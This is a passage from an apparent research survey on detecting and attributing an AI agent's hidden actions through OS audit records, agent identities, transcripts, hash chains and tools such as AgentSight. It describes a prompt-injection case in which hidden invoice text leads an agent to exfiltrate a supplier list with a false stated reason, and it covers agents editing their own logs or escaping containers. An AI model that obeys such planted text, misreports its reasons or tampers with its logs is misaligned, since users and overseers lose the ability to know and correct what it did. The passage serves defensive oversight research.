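Many agents display a running account of their reasoning, which could help users who missed the actions themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42% of survey respondents said they sometimes read less of it or skip it because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. Even if the account were better written, people would still have a reason to skip it, because there is little point in delegating a task if reading about it takes nearly as long as doing it. One interviewee said that following the reasoning too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

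Deadlines make people less likely to notice unwanted actions. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some software said they would read nothing, test the result and release it if it worked. Testing would miss any unwanted action that didn't affect the result, such as an agent copying a confidential file to another folder while writing a working program.

Some people try to follow an agent's reasoning but cannot. One interviewee had seen the reasoning disappear once the agent gave its final answer, and another found the history of operations hard to verify. Work by several agents at once was even harder to follow. One interviewee said that when an agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents, "you can't really perceive" what they are doing or which instructions they are following.

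About 63% of respondents doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed. But doubt helps detection only if it leads someone to look for other evidence, and the people with the least time are the least likely to do that. The practitioners in the study split their effort between watching agents live and reviewing the work later, and most were experienced technical users. People without that background may find the displayed reasoning even harder to use, though the study did not include them.

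These are self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and online communities. The reports explain why people stop reading but do not measure how many unwanted actions people miss as a result.

### An experiment with a hidden agent

None of these studies hid an agent's activity and measured whether the user found out. The agent experiments tested how people check visible code or watch visible actions. The hidden camera and microphone tasks by Guerra and colleagues come closest, but they used an ordinary app with a single sign of its activity, and the app changed nothing that participants could have discovered later.

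An experiment could fill this gap as follows:

1. Participants spend two weeks doing office work for a fictional firm. An agent files the firm's invoices in a covered window on the same computer. Participants agree beforehand that the agent may do things the researchers have not announced.
2. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. One group sees no sign of the agent's activity, another sees a small dot, and the third sees a short notice that names the agent and its action.
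3. On most days, the agent does only what the participant has requested. On one randomly chosen day, it also changes a supplier's bank details.
4. Participants can press a button at any time to report something unusual. The researchers record whether they report the change, how long it takes, and whether they think the agent, a colleague or somebody else made it.
5. At the end, the researchers ask an open question about what happened, and only then show a list of possible events.

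Some participants would press the button for no good reason, so another group would need to work through the two weeks without any change to the bank details. If 20% of participants with the dot reported a change, but so did 15% of those for whom nothing changed, the dot would have revealed very little. For the same reason, the researchers should keep in the analysis people who report things they could not have seen, since their answers show how often others may be guessing.

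If 5% of people noticed the change with one sign and 20% with another, the experiment would need about 75 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could not use fewer people and repeat the change with each one, because anyone who had caught the agent once would probably watch it more closely, at least for a while.

Varying the day of the change would also test for complacency. If people noticed the change less often in the second week than in the first, after days of correct work, that would support the prediction that trust in a hidden agent grows faster than it should. The researchers would need still more participants to test this. They could also have the agent do only the work people had requested, then ask them which suppliers the agent had paid. That would show how much users know about hidden work when there is no mistake to find.

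## Telling the agent's actions from the user's

A user who notices a missing file still has to work out what removed it. Suppose a small-business owner is writing a letter on a Windows PC while an agent sorts invoices in the Documents folder. At 14:03 an invoice disappears. The owner was tidying the same folder around then and may have deleted it by mistake.

Windows can record deletions if an administrator has turned on auditing for the folder. A record gives the time, the file, the account, the login session and the program that removed the file. Windows can also record which program started another. If the owner's account is called "owner", the records might show the following:

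| What happened | Account | Session | Program that deleted the file | What started that program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner deleted the invoice in File Explorer | owner | 1 | File Explorer | Windows, at login |
| The agent deleted it by clicking in File Explorer | owner | 1 | File Explorer | Windows, at login |
| The agent deleted it with a shell command | owner | 1 | A shell | The agent's app |
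| The agent deleted it under its own account | agent account | 2 | A shell | The agent's app |

The records for the owner's click and the agent's click are identical, because in both cases File Explorer deletes the file and runs as the owner. An investigator could tell them apart only with other evidence, such as the agent's own log. The shell command's record differs in the last two columns, which an investigator sees only if Windows kept the more detailed records. If the agent has a separate account, even a brief record is enough to distinguish its actions from the owner's.

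Two other clues are weaker. File Explorer normally moves a deleted file to the Recycle Bin, while a shell command usually deletes it without putting it there. If the invoice is in the bin, a command probably did not delete it, but the agent may still have done so by clicking in File Explorer. Windows also marks simulated clicks and keystrokes as injected, and a program monitoring the mouse and keyboard at 14:03 could have detected that mark. The file record does not include it, and there is no mark if the agent presses a button through the accessibility tree, because that does not produce a click.

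### The chain of parent processes

When one program starts another, the operating system records the first as the parent. An investigator can follow these links back from one program to the next. For example, an investigator might find that a shell deleted an invoice, the agent's app started the shell, and the user opened the app at 9:10.

This method needs no cooperation from the agent's developer and works on Windows, macOS and Linux, as long as something recorded the processes as they started. It shows that the command came through the agent's app, which is good evidence but not proof that the agent issued it, because some coding agents also let the user type shell commands at the agent's prompt.

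The chain is misleading when the agent uses another program to do the work. For example, if the agent schedules a job at 13:00 to clear old invoices at 14:03, the Windows task scheduler starts the job. The chain then leads to the scheduler, and the investigator has to find out separately who created the job. Similarly, when the agent clicks in File Explorer, the chain leads to File Explorer instead of the agent.

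The link between a process and its parent can also break. If the parent exits, Windows keeps the parent's process number in the child's record but may later give that number to an unrelated program, so an investigator also has to compare start times. Linux assigns the orphaned process a new parent, often the first process on the system. Windows also lets a program specify a different parent for a process it starts. Some legitimate software does this, and some malware does it to make its process chain look harmless.

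### Tags on processes and tokens

An operating system can mark a process as agent-driven when it starts, so that nobody has to trace it back to the agent later. Windows can tag the processes of an agent running in the user's own session. Microsoft says Windows can also tag their access tokens, the records attached to every process that list the account it runs under and its rights.

A program normally receives a copy of its parent's Windows token. If the tag is copied too, it would remain after the parent exits, which would fix one of the main weaknesses of the process chain. Microsoft's description does not specify whether the tag is copied.

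A tag shows that Windows, or whatever launched the process, treated the process as part of an agent's work, but it does not show who used the program later. File Explorer started when the owner logged in, so it would have no tag even when the agent clicked in it. Conversely, if the agent opens a browser and the owner then uses the same window, the owner's actions could carry the agent's tag.

### A separate agent account

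Windows checks a program's account whenever the program tries to open or delete a protected file. If the agent has its own account, the deletion record therefore names that account, and the investigator does not have to interpret a chain or a tag. A second session under the user's identity, as in *UFO2*, would change only the session number in the record.

Most helper programs also run under the agent account. According to Microsoft, connectors that Windows confines to an agent session can start other programs there but cannot run programs that modify the user's session. A shell that such a connector starts would normally run under the agent account too.

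According to Microsoft, when Windows gives an agent access to a folder, the agent's account appears in the folder's access settings. If the account is missing from the settings for Documents, the agent probably could not have deleted the invoice through its own account. This check doesn't work for folders open to every logged-in user, such as the public ones.

An account may still be too broad to identify the exact cause. Windows grants access to the user's files to the host app, through which the user works with connectors, rather than to each connector. Once the user lets one connector read their files, every connector that the host uses can read them. To find out which connector deleted the invoice, an investigator would need the log of the Windows component that passes messages between agents and connectors. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) says that this component logs every interaction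 and that each connector has its own identity.

MCP bundles, a simpler way of packaging connectors, and other apps without a Windows package identity cannot run in the contained session. Windows has a setting for testing, "Reduce protections for agent connectors", that lets connectors run with more access. If a connector running this way deletes the invoice from the user's session, the record lists the deletion under the owner's account.

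The agent account also does little to identify the agent to other computers. If the owner signs in to the accounting website from the agent's desktop, the website identifies the session by the owner's login. When the owner controls that desktop, the PC records the owner's actions under the agent's account.

### An identity in the organisation's directory

A directory, such as Microsoft's Entra, is an organisation's central list of the people, devices and programs that may sign in to its services. If an agent has its own entry in the directory, it can sign in to the firm's online storage as itself, and the storage service can record that the agent deleted an invoice. The agent's local account on the PC would not be enough, because it isn't used to sign in to the storage service.

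How clearly a record separates the agent's actions from the user's depends on the kind of access the agent has. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* distinguishes delegated access, where an agent works on behalf of a user, from access of the agent's own. Its examples include an agent that helps an employee organise their inbox and one that sorts support tickets by itself. The record for the ticket agent can name just the agent, but the inbox agent uses the employee's rights, so a useful record has to name both the agent and the employee. A widely used internet standard for exchanging sign-in tokens has a field for the party acting on someone else's behalf, but this helps only if the service reads and stores the field.

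A directory identity is the strongest of these methods because a remote service can verify it. An attacker could still steal the agent's credentials and act under its name. More commonly, the agent may not use its identity. When the owner signs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request. An agent clicking in that browser sends the same cookie, so the website attributes its actions to the owner. The website doesn't check the directory because the owner has already signed in. The agent's identity also goes unused when the agent types the owner's password or uses a service that is not connected to the directory.

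Separate identities also make it easier to respond when an agent poses a risk. Microsoft (2026) says its new controls help security teams restrict a risky agent while preserving the employee's access. If the agent and the employee shared a login, the team would have to lock out both.

### What Microsoft has released

Microsoft aims to make an agent's actions distinguishable from the user's. It calls this goal non-repudiation, a security term meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action later. In November 2025 the company introduced Agent ID, an identifier separate from the user's, so that administrators could audit everything an agent did. The agent accounts in the experimental workspace apply the same idea on a PC.

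Microsoft Execution Containers, which reached general availability in October 2026, offer two main kinds of isolation, with different consequences for attribution. Process isolation runs an agent's code in a restricted process inside the user's environment. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which need to respond quickly. It might prevent the deletion if the agent has read-only access to the Documents folder. But if the agent can change files there, the container does not by itself change which account appears in the deletion record. An investigator would need a tag, a record from the container or the chain of parent processes to attribute the deletion.

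Session isolation records the agent's activity under a separate account, with an identity either local to the PC or backed by Entra. It suits agents that run for a long time or need their own desktop.

However, the first version had no interactive desktop, so the containers offered their best attribution only to agents that didn't need to click. The experimental workspace provides a desktop, but it was still a preview.

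The containers must also prevent agents from escaping. In the June preview, Microsoft warned developers that some policies were too permissive and told them not to treat any container profile as a security boundary. An agent that escaped from a process container could start other programs as the owner. The warning predates the October release, so Microsoft may since have fixed the underlying problems.

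The table separates what people can use from what Microsoft has only tested or announced.

| Part | Status | Effect on attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Generally available since October 2026 | Limits the agent but keeps it in the user's environment |
| Session isolation | Experimental in June 2026, when it needed a test build of Windows | Records activity under a separate identity |
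| Agent accounts in the experimental workspace | Introduced as a preview in November 2025, off by default | Put the agent's account in the PC's records |
| Entra distinguishing local agents from users | Promised for "soon" in October 2026 | Would let connected services tell the two apart |
| Entra Agent ID for other companies' agent platforms | In preview, with the rollout due to finish in December 2026 | Lists these agents separately from people |
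| Agent identities for a company's internal apps, used from Cloud PCs | In preview since November 2026 | Extends agent identities to older software |
| Containers based on small virtual machines | Planned as of June 2026 | Would make it harder for an agent to escape |

The promise about Entra comes from *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the October announcement. Microsoft's developer page is similarly cautious, saying Entra "will help" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. A company that installed the containers in October could therefore limit what a coding agent did before it could rely on every record naming the agent.

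The platforms in the Entra rollout include Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, Salesforce Agentforce and services from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Their agents mostly run in the cloud. An identity for a company's cloud agents doesn't cover a copy of Claude Code that an employee starts on a laptop. Microsoft also describes the access to internal apps as limited to agents on Cloud PCs.

### macOS and Linux

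macOS has no built-in equivalent of the Windows agent account, so an agent normally runs as the user who started it. Security software can still get detailed evidence through Apple's Endpoint Security interface, which reports a deletion together with the program that carried it out, its parent and the developer's digital signature. If the agent's own program deletes the invoice, the signature identifies the company that made the agent.

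The signature is less useful when the agent acts through another program. The standard command for deleting files on a Mac, for example, carries Apple's signature, so the investigator has to follow the chain of processes, as on Windows. If the agent tells Finder, the Mac's file manager, to move the invoice to the Trash, the record shows Finder as the program that moved it.

A Mac user could create a second account for an agent and leave it logged in. The records would then distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, but the agent would lose easy access to the user's files and signed-in apps, which may be why the user wanted it on the Mac. Microsoft's containers have an experimental macOS version that uses Apple's sandbox, which restricts the agent without giving it another account.

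Linux administrators have long run web servers and databases under separate accounts, and they can do the same with agents. The Linux audit system also records both the account each process is using and the account that originally logged in. If the user logs in and then starts the agent under an account called "agent", the record can show that "agent" deleted an invoice and that the login was the user's. The login account helps establish who launched the agent, but someone who looks only at that account would wrongly blame the user for the deletion.

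When an agent shares the user's account, Linux control groups can help tell its processes from the user's. The system normally uses these groups to divide memory and processing time. A new process joins its parent's group and stays there even if the parent exits, so the group works much like a tag. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* describes Guardian Shell, a project that starts agents in isolated control groups and enforces rules for each one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent's developer does not have to change anything. Like tags, control groups miss work that the agent hands to a service outside its group.

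Other Linux projects, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, also restrict an agent's access to files, programs and the network. They are mainly meant to block unwanted actions, but a record of which sandbox an action came from can also help with attribution. InfoQ concludes that no single security model for agents dominates yet. An ordinary user who installs an agent and starts it from a terminal gets none of these protections unless the agent's developer has built them in.

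### Finding agents that nobody declared

So far we have assumed that the investigator knows an agent was on the computer, but employees may install agents without telling anyone. Security teams call these shadow agents and look for signs of them among installed apps, running programs and network connections.

Microsoft's Agent 365 combines all three. Intune, Microsoft's device management service, lists installed apps, while its security software Defender monitors running programs. Network controls in Entra can inspect an agent's traffic to websites and AI services. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft announced a feature that finds local agents. It began with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and Microsoft planned to add GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Defender was also due to show an agent's connectors, the identities associated with it and the cloud resources those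 identities could reach. This information would help an investigator decide whether an agent on the owner's PC could have deleted a file in online storage.

Suppose an employee has three agents on a laptop: a desktop app from the Microsoft Store, an extension inside a code editor, and a command-line agent installed through npm, a service that distributes programming packages. Intune's inventory covers only Store apps and conventionally installed Windows programs, according to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026). It can list the desktop app and perhaps the editor, but not the extension or the command-line agent. Defender may still recognise the command-line agent while it is running, if Microsoft supports that agent.

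KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the inventory is off by default and that devices report nothing until an administrator assigns a policy to them. The inventory covers only computers enrolled in Intune and joined to Entra. An empty list may mean either that no agents have been installed or that the inventory is still off.

Network evidence can help distinguish an agent's actions from the user's in some cases. A laptop that contacts an AI company's servers hundreds of times overnight is probably not running an ordinary chat. The difference is harder to see during the working day, because an employee asking a chatbot for advice may contact the same servers as an agent that is deleting files. An agent that uses a language model stored on the laptop may not contact an AI company.

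A company that finds an unwanted app can use Intune to mark the laptop as non-compliant and Entra to block it from company data. The block covers the whole device, even when the agent is inactive. An employee who installed an app out of curiosity could lose access to email and shared files, so KBY Technologies recommends a pilot before wider enforcement. In this preview, administrators cannot select extensions, npm packages or standalone programs for blocking. Burgerhout (2026) noted in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that nearly everything Microsoft announced for Intune at its November conference was still in preview.

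For agents that a company approves, Intune can limit the folders and network access their containers may have. The first version covers GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. If an agent requests more than the limit allows, Windows denies the request. This check doesn't apply to an agent that never requests a container.

Agent identities do not cover every agent. Windows can assign an agent account only when the agent starts through a system that creates such accounts, and Entra can issue an Agent ID only to an agent that is visible to it. Windows treats any other agent much like an ordinary program, such as a text editor. The agent runs with the employee's token, and websites accept the employee's cookies from it. Programs on a personal computer normally run this way, so the agent does not have to disguise itself as the employee.

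Microsoft's on-device registry does not solve the problem of telling an agent's actions from the user's. It offers agents only connectors that meet its rules on signing, identity and containment, but an agent can bypass the registry and delete files with a shell command. By November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a figure that excludes any unregistered agents their employees were using.

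An agent account in a record is therefore much better evidence of who acted than an employee's name. If the record for 14:03 names an agent account, the agent very probably deleted the invoice, but if it names the employee, the cause could be the employee or any program running as the employee. This ambiguity may do more harm as companies register more of their agents, because managers may start to treat an employee's name as proof that a person acted. Before accusing anyone, the security team should check which programs were running under the employee's account at 14:03, including any that the inventory cannot list.

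## Logs of what the agent did

A security team can find out which programs were running at a given moment only if something recorded them at the time. Such records may be on the user's device, the provider's servers or both, according to *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for investigating AI systems. Someone has to switch many of them on in advance. Anthropic warns companies that they cannot later recover records of employees' Claude use from before recording began.

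Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent on their Mac to send October's invoices to the accountant, then goes back to writing a letter. One invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the firm's supplier list to `audit@ledger-desk.example`. At 15:20, in a mail window behind the letter, the agent attaches `suppliers.xlsx` to an email and sends it to that address. A week later, suppliers start to receive false payment requests. The log entries in this example are invented, but real records of each kind contain similar information.

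### The agent's transcript

```
15:20:05   action: click at (1184, 92)
           stated reason: "Sending the accountant the records she asked for"
           result: [screenshot]
```

A transcript records the user's requests, the model's replies, the actions the model requested and their results. It is the only record here that includes a reason for the email, but that reason is false, because the accountant had not asked for anything. Earlier entries in the transcript are more useful, since one shows the agent typing the address and another may contain the text of the invoice, including the part that no human reader would have seen.

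*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, uses session records to link actions to their origins in this way. It separates actions the user directly requested from those the agent derived from an ambiguous request or started on its own, and classifies some as indeterminate. An investigator who hasn't found the hidden text could mistake sending the supplier list for a loose reading of the owner's request.

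Coding agents usually keep transcripts on the user's computer. According to *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex CLI writes one file per session, with every prompt, response, action and approval. Claude Code keeps similar files, and Willison (2025), a programmer, had accumulated 379 megabytes of them. Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, but it now keeps those from Claude's desktop app until the user sets a limit.

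Claude Code's transcripts are easy to alter. Anthropic says they are unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. An agent normally runs as the user, so it could edit or delete its own transcript with a shell command. The user can also delete the transcripts with one command, or stop Claude Code from writing them.

Anthropic offers large organisations a copy of the session logs that neither the employee nor the agent can edit. *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company records sessions on its own servers, from the requests that reach Claude, and keeps them for six years by default. The copy shows what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". It also leaves out images and the model's thinking, so an investigator would see that the agent clicked at certain coordinates, but not that a Send button was there. By default,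 each action's input and each piece of returned text are cut to 10,000 bytes, which could remove a hidden instruction near the end of a long document. An investigator can raise this limit to about a megabyte.

Companies can also have Cowork send events to their own monitoring system as they happen. According to Anthropic, each event includes an ID for the prompt that triggered it, so an investigator can find every event that the owner's request triggered. Current versions send only metadata unless an administrator changes this setting. For the email, the metadata would show that Claude used a tool at 15:20 and whether somebody had approved it, but not the address or the file.

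A transcript can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found this in SWE-agent, a widely used research program for coding agents. When a model requested several actions in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and saved no record of either the reply or the refusal. Requests were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. SWE-agent had not carried out these requests, so no completed action was missing, but an investigator could not have learned from the records what the model had tried to do.

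### The mail program's history

```
Sent 15:20   From: owner   To: audit@ledger-desk.example
             Subject: Supplier records   Attachment: suppliers.xlsx (48 KB)
```

The owner can find the most urgent information in the Sent folder, which contains the recipient's address and a full copy of the attachment. The folder doesn't show whether the owner or the agent clicked Send. Either way, the message comes from the owner's account, and its technical header may name the same mail program. If the agent sends the message through a connector, the header may differ, which would suggest that nobody used the mail program.

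Anyone with access to an email account, including the agent, can delete a message from the Sent folder. Some company mail servers keep a separate copy that employees can't remove. Many accounting programs keep a change log that ordinary users can't edit, while a text editor may keep no history after the user closes the file.

App histories also record changes better than they record reading. If the agent had opened 50 old emails to look for the accountant's address, the mail program might show only that a few unread messages were now marked as read.

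### The operating system's events

To attach the supplier list, the mail program has to open it through the operating system, which can record this regardless of what the agent's own log contains. The equivalent entries on three systems might look like this:

| System | Mock entry |
|---|---|
| Windows security log | 15:20:03, event 4663: Outlook, account "owner", read `suppliers.xlsx` |
| Apple's Endpoint Security | 15:20:03, file opened: Mail, signed by Apple, account "owner", `suppliers.xlsx` |
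| Linux audit | 15:20:03, file opened: Thunderbird, account "owner", login account "owner", `suppliers.xlsx` |

All three would be identical if the owner had attached the file. None contains the recipient's address or the click on Send.

Windows writes events to log files, and an administrator chooses which kinds to record. Windows can also log each new process with its full command line, which would reveal much more if the agent had sent the file with a shell command. An administrator can clear the security log, but Windows then records that somebody cleared it. According to Microsoft (2025), administrators can use the familiar event log tools to follow what agents do under their own accounts.

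Endpoint Security delivers events to security software that Apple has approved, and that software controls which events are saved. Endpoint Security keeps no log itself, so a Mac without such software has no history of these events to search. According to the security company Elastic, the software can also block some actions before they happen. Since macOS 13, the framework has also reported when an app installs something that starts automatically, according to a list published by Objective-See, which makes free security tools for the Mac. This could reveal a nightly job that an agent had set up. Endpoint Security does not report ordinary internet connections, for which Apple has a separate framework.

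Linux audit records the system calls (requests from programs to the kernel) that match an administrator's rules. A newer method, eBPF, lets a monitor load small programs into the kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a program opening a file. The kernel first checks each one and rejects it if, for example, it might never finish or might read memory it shouldn't. These programs can discard irrelevant events immediately, while tools built on Linux audit have to copy more data out of the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this overhead. Tools built on Linux audit can also lose events at busy times.

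An agent with ordinary rights cannot change these records, but one with administrator rights can stop the recording or delete the files. Companies therefore often copy events to another machine within seconds, so an attacker who later takes over the Mac can prevent new entries but cannot reach those already copied.

### Permission events in macOS 15.4

An investigator may also want to know when the agent received permission to operate the mail program, which System Settings does not show. Before macOS 15.4, released in 2025, security software had to search the system's debugging logs for changes, often long after the damage, as 9to5Mac reported. Apple then added an event to Endpoint Security for each permission that a user or the system grants or withdraws. An entry might read:

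```
15:02:11   permission: Accessibility   app: Terminal   result: allowed
           reason: user changed it in settings
```

The event can also identify the process that made the change and the one that triggered it. If software had saved this event, the investigator would know that the permission was only 18 minutes old when the email went out.

Objective-See tested the event in a beta version and found several faults. When malware started from Terminal checked its permissions, the event named Terminal instead of the malware. It would probably do the same for an agent such as Claude Code. The event also gave the reason as a user changing the settings, although no user had. When macOS refused another malicious program permission to capture the screen, it showed no prompt and sent no event. Apple's own programs with built-in permissions did not trigger the event either.

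*New TCC Modify syestem extension event doesn't send svent*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, reports another gap, in which macOS sent no event when someone with administrator rights changed the permission database directly. Someone trying to hide a change would prefer this method, though macOS 27's protected location for the database should make direct changes harder. Apple may have fixed some of the other faults since the beta.

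### The network's record

```
15:20:06   owner's Mac to mail provider   68 KB sent   encrypted
```

A firewall or router can log when a computer connected to another machine and how much data it sent. Encoding an attachment for email makes it about a third larger, so a 48 KB file becomes roughly 65 KB. The 68 KB in this entry would be consistent with the supplier list and a short message. The same log might show frequent uploads to the agent's provider around 15:20. Because the agent sends screenshots to the model, these uploads would mean it was probably active then.

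An agent on a user's Mac normally cannot alter a log on a separate firewall. But if the agent sends an email, the log won't show the message's content or recipient, because the message is encrypted and the connection goes to the mail provider whoever the recipient is. Many home routers keep no such log.

A company can get a fuller record by sending all its email through a gateway, a server that checks outgoing messages. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a teaching example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To test this, an auditor compares the agent's log with two independent logs. An authorization server records each approval, including the recipient and a hash of the attachment. The hash is a short fingerprint of the file that almost certainly changes if the file changes. The gateway records each delivery and computes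 the hash again.

For one email, the three records agree. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation that the user gave in the chat, but the authorization server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's statement. For a third email, the server's log was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot decide. Zhao notes that even complete records would not show what the person intended when they clicked to confirm.

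In the case of the supplier list, the owner could get the recipient's address from a gateway even if somebody had emptied the Sent folder. The gateway's hash of the file would also show whether the copy that left the firm matched the one still on the Mac.

### Joining the agent's words to system events

The operating system and network logs are strong evidence that the mail program opened the supplier list and that a message of about the right size left the Mac. They would look the same if the accountant had really asked for the list. The transcript includes a reason for these actions, but the hidden text had influenced that reason. An investigator has to match the logs to the transcript by comparing times and file names.

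Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, automated this comparison on Linux. Their system works as follows:

1. An eBPF program reads the messages between the agent and its language model on the agent's computer, before encryption or after decryption.
2. Another records what the agent and any processes descended from it do, such as opening files and connecting to servers.
3. AgentSight links a message to an action if the action comes from the agent's family of processes, follows the message within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or contains the same file name, web address or command.
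4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

With AgentSight, the agent's developer does not have to change anything, and the agent cannot leave an action out by failing to log it. But AgentSight reads everything the agent sends to the model, which may include passwords and private documents.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the most relevant one, they told a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server, in a command that looked like part of the build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In the other cases, AgentSight detected an agent repeating the same failed web search and showed where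 six agents working together were delaying each other. The team did not report how often AgentSight raises false alarms on ordinary work.

AgentSight can fail to link a delayed action to the agent that caused it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script, so the process does not descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window.

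AgentLoupe labels each new prompt and attaches the label to the process that sent the prompt. When that process starts another process or writes a file, the new process or file gets the same label, as does any program that later opens the file. In the researchers' test, AgentLoupe traced the scheduled script's network connection back to the request that had produced the script. In a second test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that a later session read and followed, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions.

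Two successful cases are too few to show how reliable AgentLoupe's labels are. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it misses a link or reports a false one. They acknowledge that labels could spread to too many files and processes, which would lead a monitor to attribute much of the computer's unrelated activity to the agent.

Agent-Warden, the system by Cui and colleagues, tracks files and processes in a similar way but does not read the agent's messages. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of events that was missing from the application's own log. It can show that a file came from an agent, but not which request led to it.

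All three systems slow the computer slightly. Agent-Warden made tasks take 0.2% to 3.5% longer. The table compares the other two on three programming jobs. The teams used different machines and versions of Claude Code and ran each job only three or five times, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Job | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
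|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a project | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These methods suit coding agents better than agents that click in ordinary apps. If the owner had been using Linux and had opened the mail program that morning, AgentSight's record would not show the program opening the supplier list, because the program's process would not descend from the agent's. AgentLoupe's label might have reached the mail program if the agent had written the list, but the owner wrote it. Either system would probably still have the model's instruction to click and the address it typed, but the investigator would have to connect these to the sent email by hand.

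### Hash chains

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered a log. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable by chaining its entries together. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea, which predates AI agents, to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents and to Schneier and Kelsey's later method for protecting log entries written before an attacker takes over the computer.

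Each entry gets a hash, which the log computes from the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash, and H is the hash function. Real logs generally use a function such as SHA-256, whose results are too long to work out by hand. This example instead assigns each entry a number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds that number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from h(0) = 0.

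| Entry | Number | Hash | Hash after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened the mail program | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| 2. Attached `suppliers.xlsx` | 509, or 640 once altered | 143 | 274 |
| 3. Sent the email | 377 | 810 | 871 |

The second hash is 31 × 214 + 509 = 7,143, which gives 143. The third is 31 × 143 + 377 = 4,810, which gives 810. Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "Attached `invoices.pdf`", whose number is 640. Anyone who recomputes the chain gets 274 for the second hash and 871 for the third, but the log still contains 143 and 810. The mismatch shows that something changed at entry 2. Removing the entry would also break the chain, because the third hash would no longer follow from the hash before it.

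With only a thousand possible hashes, a forger could easily find a different entry that also gives 143. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody has a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

A forger who controls the whole log can change entry 2, replace the later hashes with 274 and 871, and leave a chain that passes every check. They can also delete the last entry, since nothing after it depends on it. Somebody else must hold a copy of the latest hash for either change to be detected. If the firm's accountant had received the number 810 at 15:21, the forged chain ending in 871 would not match it.

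*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety system for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate service. Between these times, a forger could change the newest entries unnoticed, so *AuthGuard-R* suggests storing the hash after every privileged action where the risk is high. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined hashes in batches of 100 events and published one result per batch on a public blockchain, for only $2.30 per 100,000 events. Their system added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event.

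A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent had sent a second email at 15:25 without recording it, the three hashes would still be 214, 143 and 810, and every check would pass. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not aim to guarantee completeness. A chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

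### A second record from outside the agent

Comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent's software did not write reveals omissions. Dai and colleagues had a separate program log every message to and from the model, each process the agent started, and each file it changed. They compared the two logs and took an item found only in the outside log as a sign that the agent's log had left it out, and an item found only in the agent's log as a sign that the agent's software had invented or rewritten it.

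This comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false logs. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting the logs. They caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

People and language models that read only the agent's log did much worse. One model noticed 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. Another noticed 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. A carefully altered log reads normally, so reading it more closely does not help much.

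Even the record of messages can be false if the agent's software also gives the model false information. Dai and colleagues changed failed software test results to passes before the results reached the model or the log. The outside record still held the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

These experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes. For the owner's email, the nearest equivalent is to compare the agent's log with the mail provider's or gateway's list of sent messages. An email that appears only in the provider's list could be one the agent failed to log or one the owner wrote. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message. This would help if the agent used its own connection to the mail server, but not if it clicked Send in the owner's mail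 program.

Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents, and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Microsoft has adopted a more demanding design principle for its experimental agent features in Windows. Agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and Windows should be able to verify the actions with a tamper-evident audit log. Windows would need to record the actions itself, because a hash chain over the agent's own log would only show that the log had not been changed. Microsoft does not describe a finished log that meets this principle.

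### Screen recordings

```
15:20:05   mail window: recipient and suppliers.xlsx visible;
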